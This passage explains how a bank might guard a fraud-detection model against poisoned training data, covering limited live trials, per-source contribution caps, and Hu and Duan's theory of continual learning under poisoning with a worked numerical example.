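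The bank can then try the candidate on live payments from a small share of cards, such as 5%, selected at random so that an attacker can't choose which model scores a payment. A fault that floods investigators with alerts would show up within hours and affect few customers, but missed fraud takes much longer to measure. At 5%, the trial would cover about 3,500 payments a day, of which about seven are fraudulent. After 30 days the bank would have about 210 frauds, and if the candidate caught half of them, the standard error of its recall would still be about 3.5 percentage points. A limited release therefore helps the bank find faults quickly, but it can't replace tests on trusted data.

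Limiting how much training data each source can contribute reduces the damage if an attack gets past these checks. If the bank uses at most 20 recent payments from each card, an attacker with ten cards can add only 200 records, even after making 10,000 payments. With 1,000 cards, the attacker could add all 10,000 by making ten payments on each, so the bank may also need limits for devices, merchants and labellers.

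These limits affect honest sources too. A supermarket chain may account for a tenth of all payments, and a fixed limit of 1% would leave the model with too few examples of the chain's customers. The bank could instead allow each merchant up to twice its usual share. A shop that suddenly becomes popular would then have less influence than it should until somebody checked its growth and raised the limit.

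### What resistance to poison costs

Any rule that slows learning from bad records also slows learning from real change. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) analyses this conflict for models that learn from one batch of data after another. Each update reduces the error on the new batch, with a penalty for moving away from the previous model.

A model with one parameter, w, is enough to see the effect. Suppose the new batch suggests the value x, and h is the strength of the penalty. If both the error and the penalty are squared distances, the best new value is

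w_new = (x + h · w_old) / (1 + h)

Let w start at 0. The table compares a weak penalty with a strong one.

| What happens | h = 1 | h = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| The true value changes to 10: w after three batches | 8.75 | 2.71 |
| The true value stays at 0 and one batch is poisoned to suggest 10: w after that batch | 5 | 1 |

The strong penalty reduces the damage from one poisoned batch by four fifths, but it leaves w far from its new correct value after a real change. It also doesn't help much if the attacker keeps poisoning batches. If one batch in five is poisoned to pull w toward 10, the average value of w settles at 2 with either penalty.

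Hu and Duan prove more generally that if an attacker poisons a constant share of all batches and shifts them in a consistent direction, in some cases no method of this kind can guarantee that the model will approach the right answer. This holds even if each shift is limited in size, because a false shift can look statistically the same as a real one. The bank could still use outside evidence, such as trusted labels, which the theory doesn't include.

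Guarantees are possible against weaker attackers. If the attacker adds only limited noise with no consistent direction, the model can still approach the right answer, and it gets there faster with a penalty that restricts changes to the most sensitive parameters more strongly. If the attacker poisons only a few batches, however strongly, the operator can compare each update with the one before it. An unusually large difference suggests poisoning but doesn't show which of the two batches was bad, so the method discards both updates.

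In experiments on two image datasets, Hu and Duan poisoned 10 of 100 batches. The method detected every attack, and on the dataset where they reported the comparison, accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model. But if no two poisoned batches were consecutive, the method would discard ten honest batches along with the ten poisoned ones. At the bank, with one batch a day, the model would lose two days of learning with each alarm.

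The mathematical guarantee for this method covers linear models and assumes that the attacker changes only labels. It also assumes that the true relation between inputs and outcomes never changes, so it doesn't cover concept drift. The method's design suggests that after a sudden, lasting change in fraud, the bank would discard the last old batch and the first new one because they would differ sharply. It would then accept the next two batches because they would resemble each other. For the same reason, it would probably accept poisoned batches from an attacker who poisoned every later batch in the same way.
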